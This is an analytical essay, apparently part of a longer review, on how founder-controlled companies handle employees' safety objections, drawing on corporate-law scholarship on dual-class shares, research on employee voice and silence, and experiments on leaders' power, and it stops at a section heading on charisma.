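# Founder-Controlled Companies and What Happens to Internal Safety Objections

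## Founder control and risk dissent: the basic concepts

A founder-centric company is one in which a founder dominates decisions through votes, the board of directors or personal authority. Risk dissent is an employee's objection that a product, test or decision is unsafe. When an employee of a founder-centric company raises such an objection, does it reach someone who can act on it, and does that person heed it? A founder who can overrule everyone else can also halt a launch that everyone else wants, so the claim that a dominant founder makes both outcomes less likely needs evidence.

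Fisch (2026), a corporate law scholar, observed at a conference that controlling shareholders are becoming more common in the United States and play a role in many economically important companies. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has recently loosened its limits on such shareholders. In *Controllers Unbound*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) expect controlled companies to become more common as a result.

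### Where a founder's power comes from

Founder control, in the strict sense, is a founder's legal power to win shareholder votes or choose directors. A founder can have this power without personal influence, and vice versa.

Votes matter because shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. A founder who casts most of the votes can replace any director who tries to remove them. Founders who have sold large stakes to investors often keep their majority through dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others, so that votes and ownership come apart. Suppose the founder's shares carry ten votes each, all other shares carry one, and the founder owns a fraction x of the company. The founder then wins a vote against everyone else combined when

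10x > 1 − x, which means 11x > 1, or x > 1/11.

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can hold a majority of the votes with about 9.1% of the company's shares, if all other shares carry one vote. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares, in which a founder with 91 ten-vote shares casts 910 votes and the owners of the other 909 shares cast 909. With k votes per founder share, the founder needs more than 1/(k + 1) of the shares.

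| Votes per founder share | Stake the founder must exceed to outvote everyone else |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 70 | 1.4% |

The bottom rows are real cases. Lyft and Pinterest went public with twenty-vote shares, and the games company Zynga gave its founder, Mark Pincus, seventy votes a share. The formula assumes that only the founder holds high-vote shares. If early investors hold some too, the founder needs a larger stake, at least until those investors sell and their shares convert to ordinary ones. Of the 122 controlled dual-class companies that Bebchuk and Kastiel examined in 2017, 43% used a ratio of ten to one and another 8% used a higher one. In practice, a founder can have control with well under half the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel said on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance that, as a rule of thumb, about 30% gives effective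 control.

A loyal board is another source of power. In some companies the loyalty has a legal basis. The family that controls the New York Times Company, for example, elects 70% of the directors while owning less than 11% of the capital. In others it rests on friendship and shared business. *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), a Delaware judgment on Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, describes such ties. Musk owned 21.9% of the company. The chair of the compensation committee had known him for 15 years, and another director in the small group that worked on the pay plan regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. The chair testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things". The case concerned pay, but an employee with a safety objection to a chief executive's decision would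 have to take it to directors like these.

A leader can have personal authority without owning shares or having friends on the board. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, called this charismatic authority. People obey the leader because they regard that person as having exceptional powers, and their recognition makes the authority valid. Such a leader treats those who resist as "delinquent in duty". The authority tends to disappear if the leader goes too long without success.

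The modern corporate version is the "superstar CEO". In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) trace this power to a widespread belief among shareholders that only this person can produce superior returns. One of their examples is Jamie Dimon of J.P. Morgan, who did not found the bank, so a CEO can have charisma without being a founder. They also argue that even directors with no ties to a superstar may hesitate to confront one, which means that adding independent directors, the usual remedy for a loyal board, may do little against charisma. In practice, the sources of power reinforce one another. A founder whom investors think indispensable can bargain for high-vote shares when the company goes public, and keeps those votes after investors stop believing it.

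Delaware law now recognises only part of this. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, which governs conflicted transactions, a controlling stockholder is someone with a majority of the votes, someone with the right to choose a majority of the board, or someone with at least a third of the votes plus managerial authority that together amount to majority power. Musk's 21.9% stake in Tesla is below the one-third minimum, but McCormick had found that he controlled the company for the purposes of the pay deal because of his stake, his ties to directors and his standing as a superstar. Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* points out that the Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay award in December 2025 without settling whether she was right about control. A list of legally "controlled" companies will therefore miss some founder-centric ones.

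### The route of an objection

Researchers who study speaking up at work use the terms voice and silence. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation, and silence as withholding them. Escalation means passing an objection up to someone with the power to stop or change the decision. Suppression means preventing an objection from being made, passed on or acted on, through punishment, contracts, reorganisation or filtering.

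Employees can object only to problems they know about. *Opportunities for nurses to address employee voice in health care providers*, a review, makes clear that silence also implies knowledge of a problem, so an engineer who never saw a failed test has not kept silent about it. Managers who want no objections can limit what employees see by dividing the data among teams so that nobody sees all of it, restricting access to incident logs, or canceling the test. This is the hardest form of suppression to prove, because companies also keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons, and from outside a lack of objections looks much like a lack of problems.

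The employee then has to tell someone, usually a manager. At this stage, suppression mostly takes the form of retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern. *Weaponizing the Appraisal*, a study of a multinational company in Saudi Arabia, lists public shaming and the coercive use of performance reviews among the responses that destroy people's willingness to speak. But retaliation may not be the main thing that keeps people quiet. In the hospital case study *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior*, staff reported hostile reactions, but getting no reaction was perhaps more common. Some stopped raising concerns because they saw a risk in doing so and no likely benefit. An article from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, also cites evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. Neglect of this kind silences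 people as punishment does, but without anyone intending it, so not every silent employee has been suppressed.

Few line managers can cancel a product, so the objection has to travel upward. In interviews for *Making soft intelligence hard*, a study of several hospitals, senior leaders stressed that they welcomed safety concerns, and every site had ways to report them. Yet participants at every site sensed that much relevant information never reached managers. Part of the reason is that each person who passes on a warning, like the employee who first raised it, risks being blamed for the bad news. Losses at each level compound, so if each of four managers passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 41% reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

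A manager can also filter objections deliberately, by withholding a report, removing its figures, or sending it for review to the person whose decision it criticises. A New Zealand midwife interviewed for *Beyond the Individual*, a study of workplace bullying, recalled that her unit's joint complaint "got quashed by management". She then took it to the chief executive herself, also without success. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, a 2026 review, recommends a rule that names the next person to contact when the first lacks authority or does not answer. Such a rule is a partial defence, but in a founder-centric company the list of next contacts may be short, and everyone on it may answer to the founder.

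At the point of decision, a founder or another executive can suppress an objection by keeping it out of the discussion. They can leave the safety lead out of the meeting, dissolve the team before it delivers its findings, or set the launch date before asking for the risk assessment.

An employee whose objection is not addressed can leave or turn to whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a formal internal channel, to a regulator or to the public. Companies can discourage whistleblowing with confidentiality agreements, severance pay that depends on a promise not to criticise, or the threat of a lawsuit. If the employee leaves quietly, the company loses the person who knew about the danger. Research on ordinary voice is of limited help at this last stage. Morrison's later review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022), deliberately excludes external whistleblowing from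 the definition of voice and notes how little the field has found out about employees who know of misconduct.

### Suppressed and overruled objections

Accounts of corporate disasters often fail to distinguish between suppressing a safety objection and overruling it. Suppose an engineer finds that a battery overheats in one test out of fifty. If her manager deletes the figure from the summary and the founder approves the launch, the manager has suppressed the objection. If the founder reads the figure, asks what a redesign would cost and launches anyway, the founder has overruled it. Customers face the same battery either way, and a newspaper could truthfully report in both cases that the company launched despite internal warnings.

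To tell an overruled objection from a buried one, an investigator needs to know who received it, whether it arrived before the decision and with its substance intact, and what happened afterwards to the person who made it. An overruled objection reached someone with the power to stop the decision, who considered it and chose otherwise. That choice may have been reckless, or it may have been right, since objectors are sometimes mistaken and almost any product carries some risk. An ignored objection, which nobody blocked or answered, falls between the two. The review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* reports that health workers who know of a problem often either speak up and are ignored or say nothing. Someone who never got an answer cannot easily tell whether a superior considered the warning and rejected it or never read it, and so may sincerely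 describe an overruled objection as a buried one. A written refusal with reasons would settle the question and leave a record for any later inquiry.

Some cases involve both overruling and suppression. A founder may listen to an objection in full, reject it, and then push the objector out. This overrules the first warning and probably suppresses the next, because colleagues saw what happened. Another midwife in *Beyond the Individual* concluded from how someone else's case was handled that "I could never complain".

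The difference matters most for choosing a remedy. Giving employees a protected route to the board or to a regulator should help if their objections never reach the founder. But if the founder hears the objections and rejects them, a better route only delivers the same warning sooner, and the company needs someone else with the power to say no.

### Why comparison is hard

Most of the evidence of silence described above comes from hospitals, which rarely have a controlling founder. Fear of punishment, unanswered reports and managers who hold back bad news are common in many kinds of organisations, so finding them at a founder-centric company does not show that the founder caused them. Testing that requires a comparison with a company that has no founder in charge, ideally one in a similar business and under similar commercial pressure. Such a company would be run by a professional CEO, meaning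 a chief executive who did not found the company and whom the board can dismiss. Boeing, where engineers objected to safety risks long after the founder had gone, is the usual candidate. One such company can show that warnings can fail without a founder in charge, but not how much difference founders make on average.

A deeper difficulty is that failures are far better documented than heeded warnings. After a crash or a fraud, investigators seize emails, lawyers question witnesses under oath and journalists find former employees. When a company heeds a warning, the only trace may be a delayed launch or a redesigned part, and outsiders have little reason to ask why.

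Disaster files can mislead readers about how often a company disregards warnings. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 serious warnings and heeds 900 of them. Disaster follows one in ten of the warnings it disregards and none of those it heeds, so the public learns of ten disasters, and the file on each contains a disregarded warning. A second company heeds only 500 of its 1,000 warnings and, at the same rate, has fifty disasters, each with a disregarded warning in its file. Reading one file from each company would not reveal that the second disregards warnings five times as often. That comparison requires a count of all the warnings each company received, which outsiders almost never have.

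Even insiders may not know about every objection. A health service manager interviewed for *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, a study of the English National Health Service, thought staff there were probably more open than elsewhere but added that "you don't know what you don't know". Case records also miss objections that turned out to be wrong, because nobody investigates a product that worked after a founder launched it over a colleague's protest. The records therefore tend to exaggerate both how often companies disregard warnings and how often the person warning was right. If reporters also prefer stories about famous founders, comparisons between founder-controlled companies and others will be even more biased.

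Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. Theorists can explain why a founder might silence a warning or carry it further, but not how often either happens. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a powerful leader on people's willingness to speak up, though participants usually have less at stake than a career. Survey researchers reach real employees but have to rely on what they will admit. Statistical comparisons include companies that never had a scandal, but results are easier to measure than warnings. The case records of Theranos, OceanGate, Facebook and Boeing let a reader follow a single objection from the person who raised it to the final decision, but they have the bias toward failure just described. The evidence on AI companies is newer and thinner, and consists largely of ownership filings, accounts by people who left, and recent laws.

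## Why founder control might silence warnings or carry them further

No established theory deals specifically with founders and safety warnings. Management scholars have explained why employees in general keep quiet, and law professors have debated whether founders should keep control of public companies, mostly with shareholders' money in mind. Both bodies of work have implications for internal safety objections, but the scholars mostly did not draw those implications themselves.

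### Reasons to expect silence

In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of an article they published in 2000, Morrison and Milliken try to explain why whole workforces go quiet. They start with top managers' fear of negative feedback. People tend to ignore criticism or attack the critic, and managers see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening than criticism from above. Many managers also believe, without saying so, that employees are out for themselves, that top management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, rarely ask for feedback and treat objections as mere resistance to change. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. They often overestimate the danger. If someone dissents and then misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason, whether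 or not it was. Management may take the silence for consensus.

Some of the conditions Morrison and Milliken describe fit a founder-centric company well, though they do not single out founders. Decisions are centralised, and the same people may lead the company for decades, which gives their shared assumptions time to become fixed. One proposed remedy is to bring in new top managers, but nobody can replace a founder who holds most of the votes. Other conditions fit a professional CEO better. Morrison and Milliken expect more silence in companies that have many levels of hierarchy or hire top managers from outside, because both widen the gap between top managers and everyone else. An outsider hired to run a large manufacturer, for example, is further from the engineers than a founder who hired the first ten of them.

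A founder can also end up with few objectors without silencing anyone. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations attract and select people who resemble those already there, and lose those who don't fit. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe this as a cycle that makes members more alike over time. The cycle starts with the founder. According to *Embedding Leader Traits* (2020), a founder's goals express the founder's personality and attract similar people, and the founder then picks first members with similar traits and values. If a founder regards caution as timidity, people who worry about risk may never apply or may leave within a year, and those who stay may sincerely see nothing to object to.

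The evidence for this sorting is mixed. Some research supports the idea that an organisation's members grow more alike over time, but one test of who joins and another of who leaves found little sign of it. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations and found that those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in no other need measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between personality similarity and who left. Both tests concerned general personality, though, and sorting by faith in a founder's mission could be strong even where sorting by personality is weak. Sorting could also favour caution, since a founder known for obsessing over safety would presumably attract people who worry about it.

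When doubters leave, the criticism that remains can also weaken. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished exit, which means leaving a declining organisation, from voice, which means trying to fix it. He argued that exit can weaken voice when the most valuable members are the ones who go. His examples include Nigeria's railways, where the loss of the most quality-conscious customers did not force any improvement and left fewer people to demand one. Similarly, when unhappy shareholders sell and unhappy engineers resign, the share price may fall and hiring may become harder, but a founder with a majority of the votes stays in charge and has fewer critics.

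Loyalty keeps some doubters from leaving, but it can also delay their objections. Hirschman, writing about immigrants to the United States, suggested that people who have given up a lot to join something put off admitting their doubts and may at first blame themselves for being unhappy. If they can no longer ignore the doubts, they may speak up with unusual force because they badly want the place to live up to its image. Early employees who accepted low pay and long hours for a founder's mission might behave the same way. If so, their silence in the first few years would be weak evidence that they had no concerns.

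*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) accepts that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it goes public, but objects to making the founder's control permanent. The advantages of the founder's leadership tend to fade as the business changes, and the harm from having nobody who can remove the founder tends to grow. The founder also has a reason to keep control after it has stopped being good for the company, because giving it up means losing all of its private benefits and getting only a fraction of the gain in the company's value. The paper proposes sunsets, under which a dual-class structure expires after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend it.

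Their argument is about investors, but a founder's judgement of warnings could also get worse over time. A founder who designed every part of the company's first product may barely understand its tenth, and still have the final say on whether to launch it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) defends permanent control by arguing that sophisticated parties negotiate the terms when a company goes public. The terms vary considerably, some companies adopt sunsets voluntarily, and fewer than 20% of companies going public use dual-class shares. This is a reasonable response to concerns about investors but a weaker one to concerns about safety, because the engineers who will raise objections and the customers who will use the product take no part in the negotiation.

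### Reasons to expect protection

The main theoretical defence of founder control tries to explain why founders insist on a controlling stake when it ties up their wealth in one company. The usual explanation had been that controllers want to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense, but Goshen and Hamdani offer another in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that many founders have a strategy they believe will beat the market but whose merits they cannot prove to outsiders. Control protects that strategy from investors who lose faith halfway through. Goshen and Hamdani call the value a founder attaches to such a strategy "idiosyncratic vision".

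Their main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company, wanted to start selling cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design first. The investors eventually shut the firm down. After the same quarrel at his second firm, the Henry Ford Company, the investors replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed the company Cadillac. Ford insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that Leland successfully produced the car Ford had designed. The story therefore explains why founders value control but doesn't prove that they are right to resist investors.

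Ford's delays were about design quality, but a delay for safety creates the same difficulty. When a chief executive asks for six more months and more money, investors often cannot tell whether the product needs the time, the executive is incompetent, or the executive is hiding that the business is doomed. The test results that would reassure them may be secret or too technical for them to assess. If the engineer's warning was correct and the company fixes the fault, no accident happens, so nothing proves the delay was worthwhile. A professional CEO who heeds the warning may look like one who missed a deadline, and the board can dismiss that person for it, but a founder with a majority of the votes can tolerate investors' suspicion.

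Part of this argument assumes that short-sighted stock markets force a professional CEO to worry about the next quarter's results. Goshen and Hamdani call that claim controversial but cite models and evidence for it, including a finding that companies invested less when executives' performance pay had a shorter time frame. Safety testing resembles investment in that the company pays now and benefits later, so the comparison is reasonable, though it isn't direct evidence about safety testing. Founders also face commercial pressure. A start-up can run out of cash whoever holds the votes, and a founder may want to beat a rival to market more than any shareholder does.

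The effect of founder control also depends on the size of the founder's stake. Suppose a safety delay would cost a company $100 million. A sole owner would bear the whole loss, while a founder with 10% of the shares and most of the votes would bear $10 million and leave $90 million to the other shareholders. Dual-class shares therefore reduce the founder's personal loss from a decision they control, whether a cautious founder is delaying a product for safety or a stubborn one is persisting with a favourite project that is losing money.

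Stubbornness is an important part of the theory. Goshen and Hamdani write that a sole owner can pursue an idea for as long as she wants, even if every expert in the field thinks it is bound to fail. They have business experts in mind, but the same freedom would let a controlling founder dismiss an engineer's evidence that a design is dangerous. It would also let a founder who believes the engineer act on the warning despite opposition.

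Another argument for founders is that warnings reach them through fewer layers of management, but the number of layers depends mainly on the size of the company. In a small company, an engineer can talk to the founder directly, so no middle manager can soften the message. This fits what Morrison and Milliken say about tall hierarchies. But a founder with 50,000 employees has far more middle managers than a hired chief executive with thirty. A short chain also leaves the employee with fewer people to turn to if the founder is hostile.

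### An invented example of the choice to speak

Silence can be a sensible choice for an employee who expects a manager to react badly, as Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, point out. A simple inequality captures the calculation. An employee speaks up if

p × b > q × c

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, b is what that change is worth to the employee, q is the chance of punishment, and c is what the punishment would cost. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let b = 100 and c = 200, so that punishment is twice as bad as a successful warning is good. The employee then speaks only if p is more than twice q.

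Suppose a company has a professional CEO who acts on every warning that arrives, but a warning must first go through three layers of management, each with a 0.7 chance of passing it on. The chance that the CEO acts on a warning is then p = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The table compares this company with two whose founders hear warnings directly.

| Company | p | q | p × b | q × c | Employee's choice |
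|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CEO, three layers | 0.343 | 0.10 | 34.3 | 20 | Speaks |
| Receptive founder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60 | 10 | Speaks |
| Unreceptive founder | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 | 60 | Stays silent |

The result for the professional CEO depends on the number of layers. With five layers instead of three, p falls to 0.168 and the expected benefit falls to 16.8. That is less than 20, so the employee stays silent even though nobody at the company has become more hostile.

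Protection from retaliation does more good where someone at the top is willing to listen. Suppose a strict law cuts the chance of punishment at the unreceptive founder's company from 0.3 to 0.03. The employee still stays silent, because the expected benefit of speaking is 5 and the expected cost is 6. If the law removed the risk entirely, the employee would speak, but would change the decision only one time in twenty. At the company with five layers, halving the risk of punishment from 0.1 to 0.05 would be enough to make the employee speak, because the expected benefit of 16.8 would exceed the expected cost of 10.

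The inequality also helps separate causes that are easy to confuse. A founder's votes weaken the board, which might otherwise raise p by overruling the founder or lower q by restraining the founder from punishing people. Charisma affects the employee's own judgement, since someone who thinks the founder is nearly always right may doubt the warning and so see less value in changing the decision. Commercial pressure makes delay more expensive and lowers p at any company, founder-controlled or not.

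Not all employees calculate this way, and some speak up out of duty even when they expect to lose by it. The inequality also leaves out the option to quit. An employee with other job offers has less to lose from being fired, which should make speaking up easier, but can also leave without saying anything.

### A wider spread of outcomes

Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that half of all founders are receptive and half are not. Employees speak up at the receptive founders' companies, where 60% of their warnings change the decision, and stay silent at the others. The average across all the founders' companies is then 30%, slightly below the 34.3% at the company with the professional CEO, although the founders' companies differ widely from one another. The founders' average would be higher than the professional CEO's if more than about 57% of founders were receptive (0.343 ÷ 0.6).

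Founder control may therefore widen the spread of outcomes instead of moving them all in one direction. The example partly assumes this result, since it includes two kinds of founder but only one kind of professional CEO, and professional CEOs also differ from one another. They probably differ less than founders do, because a board can dismiss a CEO who ignored warnings, once the problems become too big to hide, or one whose caution has cost too much profit. Dismissals therefore remove some people at both extremes. In a company with several layers, the response to a warning also depends on the temperaments of several managers, while a founder who hears warnings directly may decide alone. Employees who see a founder thank or fire a colleague for a warning adjust their own behaviour, which further widens the gap between founder-led companies.

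Some forces limit how much founder-controlled companies differ from one another. Investors choose which founders to fund and may turn away the most reckless, and regulators and courts can punish a dangerous company whoever controls it. Researchers can partly estimate how strong these forces are by statistically comparing founder-led companies with others, and they can use experiments on power to test how much a leader's manner changes who speaks.

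### Where the theories disagree

If founder control mainly silences people, founder-controlled companies should heed a smaller share of warnings, on average, than comparable companies with professional CEOs. If it mainly protects warnings, they should heed a larger share. If it mainly makes companies vary more in how they respond, the averages could be about the same, with founder-controlled companies over-represented among both the best and the worst at heeding warnings. In that case, an admirer and a critic of founders could each list many real examples without refuting the other.

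The theories also differ on what happens over time. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, extended to safety, implies that warnings fare worse the longer a founder has been in control. Goshen and Hamdani's theory does not require such a decline. If employees learn from how a founder treats their colleagues, and like-minded people keep joining, companies that handle warnings well should get better at it and those that handle them badly should get worse.

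Case records can show where warnings stop. If Morrison and Milliken are right, investigators of a failure at a founder-centric company should find few written objections and many employees who say afterwards that they knew about the problem. If the founder's conviction was the obstacle, investigators should find objections that the founder heard and overruled. If objections were written down but never got past middle management, that would suggest the obstacle was hierarchy, which is a problem at any large company.

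The kind of warning should matter as well. Ford accepted delay because it served the car he wanted to build. A founder like that might readily postpone a launch to fix a faulty part but reject a warning that the whole product is a mistake. If this is right, founder-controlled companies should do relatively well with warnings that take time or money to address and relatively badly with warnings that threaten the founder's central idea. A founder who fears any criticism would resist both kinds.

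Companies where a sunset clause ends the founder's voting control but the founder stays on as chief executive offer a last test of whether the founder's votes or reputation blocks warnings. If the votes were the obstacle, employees should find it easier to get a warning heeded, because the board can now overrule or dismiss the founder. If the obstacle was the founder's reputation for being right, little should change until that reputation suffers.

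## Experiments and surveys on speaking up to powerful leaders

Psychologists and management researchers have tested several steps in these theories, mostly with ordinary managers or with students in a laboratory. They have found that a leader's power can keep people from sharing information, but that fairly small changes in the leader's behaviour can prevent this. None of the experiments compared a founder with a professional CEO.

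### How often employees keep quiet, and why

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* drew on interviews with 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance, advertising and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at their current company, 27% said they were comfortable only with certain people or on certain subjects, and 23% said they were definitely not comfortable.

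It is easy to read too much into the 85% figure. It includes anyone who had kept quiet about a concern even once, and the interviewees had been in their jobs for four years on average. All of them were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, and people with a relevant experience may have been more likely to volunteer. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error from about 71% to 93%. Most of the concerns they had kept quiet about were not dangerous. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%) and pay (27.5%). None of the eight main categories concerned the safety of a product.

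Twelve of the 40 said they kept quiet because they feared being labelled a troublemaker or complainer, 11 feared damaging a relationship they relied on, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, nine feared losing a job or promotion, and eight did not want to hurt someone else. The counts are close, so their order means little, but the answers suggest that banning retaliation would leave many reasons for silence in place. One consultant worried less about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family". That worry could be stronger in a small start-up where everyone has worked beside the founder for years, though the researchers did not compare types of company.

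Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. This fits Morrison and Milliken's theory that whole workforces go quiet together, although it relies on each person's account of what their colleagues were thinking.

Some silence may have little to do with the current boss. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied employees' taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Their interviews at a large corporation suggested that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. Someone who learned in an earlier job never to contradict a boss in a meeting may follow the same rule under a founder who would welcome objections, so even a receptive founder may hear few at first.

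Most of this research covers voice in general, which includes both promotive voice, meaning ideas for improvement, and prohibitive voice, meaning warnings about harm. Prohibitive voice is closer to risk dissent. When researchers pool many studies, more than a third of the factors they examine, including the leader's openness, have different associations with the two kinds. Employees who offer more ideas tend to perform better in their jobs, while those who give more warnings tend to perform worse. Since bosses often rate performance, this may partly reflect what they think of people who bring bad news. Because of these differences, studies that combine ideas and warnings are a poor guide to what happens to safety objections.

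*An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (2023) describes a study in which Bilotta and colleagues examined the relationship between how fair an organisation is and how many of its patients die. Employee voice accounted for 39% of the variance in that relationship. Bilotta and colleagues suggest that staff who see a colleague or supervisor do something unsafe use the organisation's general fairness to judge whether they would suffer for reporting it. A well-run hospital may also be fairer, more open and safer for reasons unrelated to one another. But if the explanation is right, employees deciding whether to raise a safety objection would judge a founder partly by decisions that have nothing to do with safety, such as how the founder handled layoffs.

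### What power does to the person in charge

Tost, Gino and Larrick tested whether leaders who feel powerful get less information from their teams in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013). They made some leaders feel powerful by having them write four or five sentences about a time they had power over someone. Other leaders wrote about a trip to the supermarket or did no writing. The teams then worked on problems in which each member knew something the others did not.

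In one experiment, 106 students in 20 teams took part in a computer simulation of an Everest climb, with roles such as leader, physician and photographer. They had to pool information about weather, health and supplies. In another, teams of three had half an hour to solve a murder mystery with 45 clues that everyone had and eight that only one member had. In the third, teams of four chose a finance chief from three candidates. The best candidate looked bad based on the information everyone had, and the team could discover that this candidate was the best only by combining what each member knew.

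The table gives the results for teams with a formal leader. For the finance-chief task, it leaves out teams whose leader was reminded to value the members' views.

| Task | Leader's share of talking: powerful vs. neutral | Equal share | Team's result: powerful vs. neutral leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest climb (20 teams) | 33% vs. 19% | 20% | 59% vs. 76% of goals reached |
| Murder mystery (24 teams) | 42% vs. 33% | 33% | 25% vs. 75% of teams correct |
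| Finance chief (18 teams) | 35% vs. 24% | 25% | 0% vs. 56% of teams correct |

The neutral leaders talked roughly as much as anyone else. Those who had written about power took between 27% and 64% more than an equal share of the talking time, and their teams did worse. In the murder mystery, members of these teams learned an average of 4.2 of the eight unshared clues, against 5.4 in the other teams. Nobody had threatened the team members, and they had no jobs to lose. A leader can apparently miss information just by talking when someone else would have offered it. In a company, an engineer with a worrying test result might say nothing because the meeting ended before she had a chance to speak.

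The effect depended on having a formal title. In another 24 teams, the researchers gave the same writing exercises to someone without a "LEADER" name tag. Writing about power made people come across as slightly more autocratic with or without the tag, but without it they did not talk significantly more, and their teams did about as well as the others. Tost and colleagues conclude that people let someone dominate a discussion when that person holds a formal position. Since professional CEOs also hold one, the experiment gives no reason to expect founders to be worse than them unless founders also feel more powerful, which the researchers did not test.

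A short reminder removed the effect. In the finance-chief task, the researchers told some leaders that every member had something unique to contribute and that hearing everyone's view could be critical. At least half of these leaders' teams chose correctly, whether or not the leader had written about power. The reminder is easy to give, but these leaders had no stake in which candidate was chosen. A founder who has promised investors a launch date may know that the engineers have something to contribute and still not want to hear it.

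These results need caution because the samples were very small. In the murder mystery, nine of 12 teams with a neutral leader found the culprit, against three of 12 with a powerful one. If the split had been eight against four, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Several tests of whether the title or the reminder mattered fell close to the usual threshold for significance, on both sides of it. The effects are also surprisingly large for a few sentences of writing, which the Everest leaders had done the day before. Large effects in small experiments often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiments. The figures for talking time are members' own estimates, because nobody recorded the conversations.

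Tost and colleagues also accept that a dominant leader may do less harm when the leader knows much more than the team, and may even help in a crisis. Many founders would say this describes them, and some would be right in a company's early years.

There is a separate concern about the data. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard University placed Francesca Gino on leave and requested the retraction of four articles because of concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* was not one of the four. Six of Gino's co-authors then created Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers state who collected the data for papers they wrote with her. The site lists Gino as involved in data collection for all three of the power experiments. Her involvement is a reason to give the results less weight until researchers who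 had no part in the original work have repeated them, but the site does not judge the papers, and its list is not evidence that the results are wrong.

Research on employees' own sense of power, which did not involve Gino, suggests something similar. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless was an important reason employees stayed silent. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, the effect was significantly smaller when employees thought their supervisor was open to input.

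Founder control may not make employees feel less powerful. An engineer cannot outvote a professional CEO either, and the board's power over that CEO makes her feel more powerful only if she knows about it and thinks the board might take her side. Many employees have probably never thought about who elects the directors.

### Leaders who ask and leaders who avoid asking

Some leaders discourage warnings because they doubt their own competence. *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (Fast, Burris and Bartel, 2014) reports a field study in which managers who doubted their ability to manage asked employees for less input and heard less from them. In an experiment, participants led to doubt their managerial ability were less willing to ask for an employee's views and harsher in judging an employee who spoke up. The researchers attributed this to defensiveness.

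This finding could mean that founders are more willing to hear objections, or less. A founder who has built a successful company may be secure enough to hear that a design is flawed, while a newly hired chief executive may take the same remark as a sign that the staff don't respect outsiders. But a brilliant engineer who founded a company of ten and now runs one of 10,000 may have real doubts about managing it. The founder could then become less willing to listen as the company grows, even if the same people hold the votes.

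*Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* links managers' failure to ask for employees' views to a lack of personal control and long-term orientation, an explanation more favourable to founders. Asking about problems is awkward for a manager who lacks the budget or authority to fix them, and pointless for one who expects to leave before they matter. A founder with most of the votes can usually act on a warning and often plans to stay for decades. This explanation differs from Goshen and Hamdani's theory, which concerns investors' impatience rather than managers' reluctance to ask.

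These findings are compatible with the power experiments. Power may give leaders more reason to ask for bad news and also make them more likely to talk over the answer. Which effect is stronger could depend on ordinary habits, such as whether the founder speaks first or last in a meeting.

A leader's good example may not be enough to get employees to report misconduct. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) found that ethical leaders and ethical co-workers together encouraged employees to report it internally. An employee might trust a founder and still hesitate to report a fault that would stop her team's launch, because she has to keep working with that team. Co-workers' influence also limits how much credit or blame a founder deserves for what employees report.

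### What charisma does to followers

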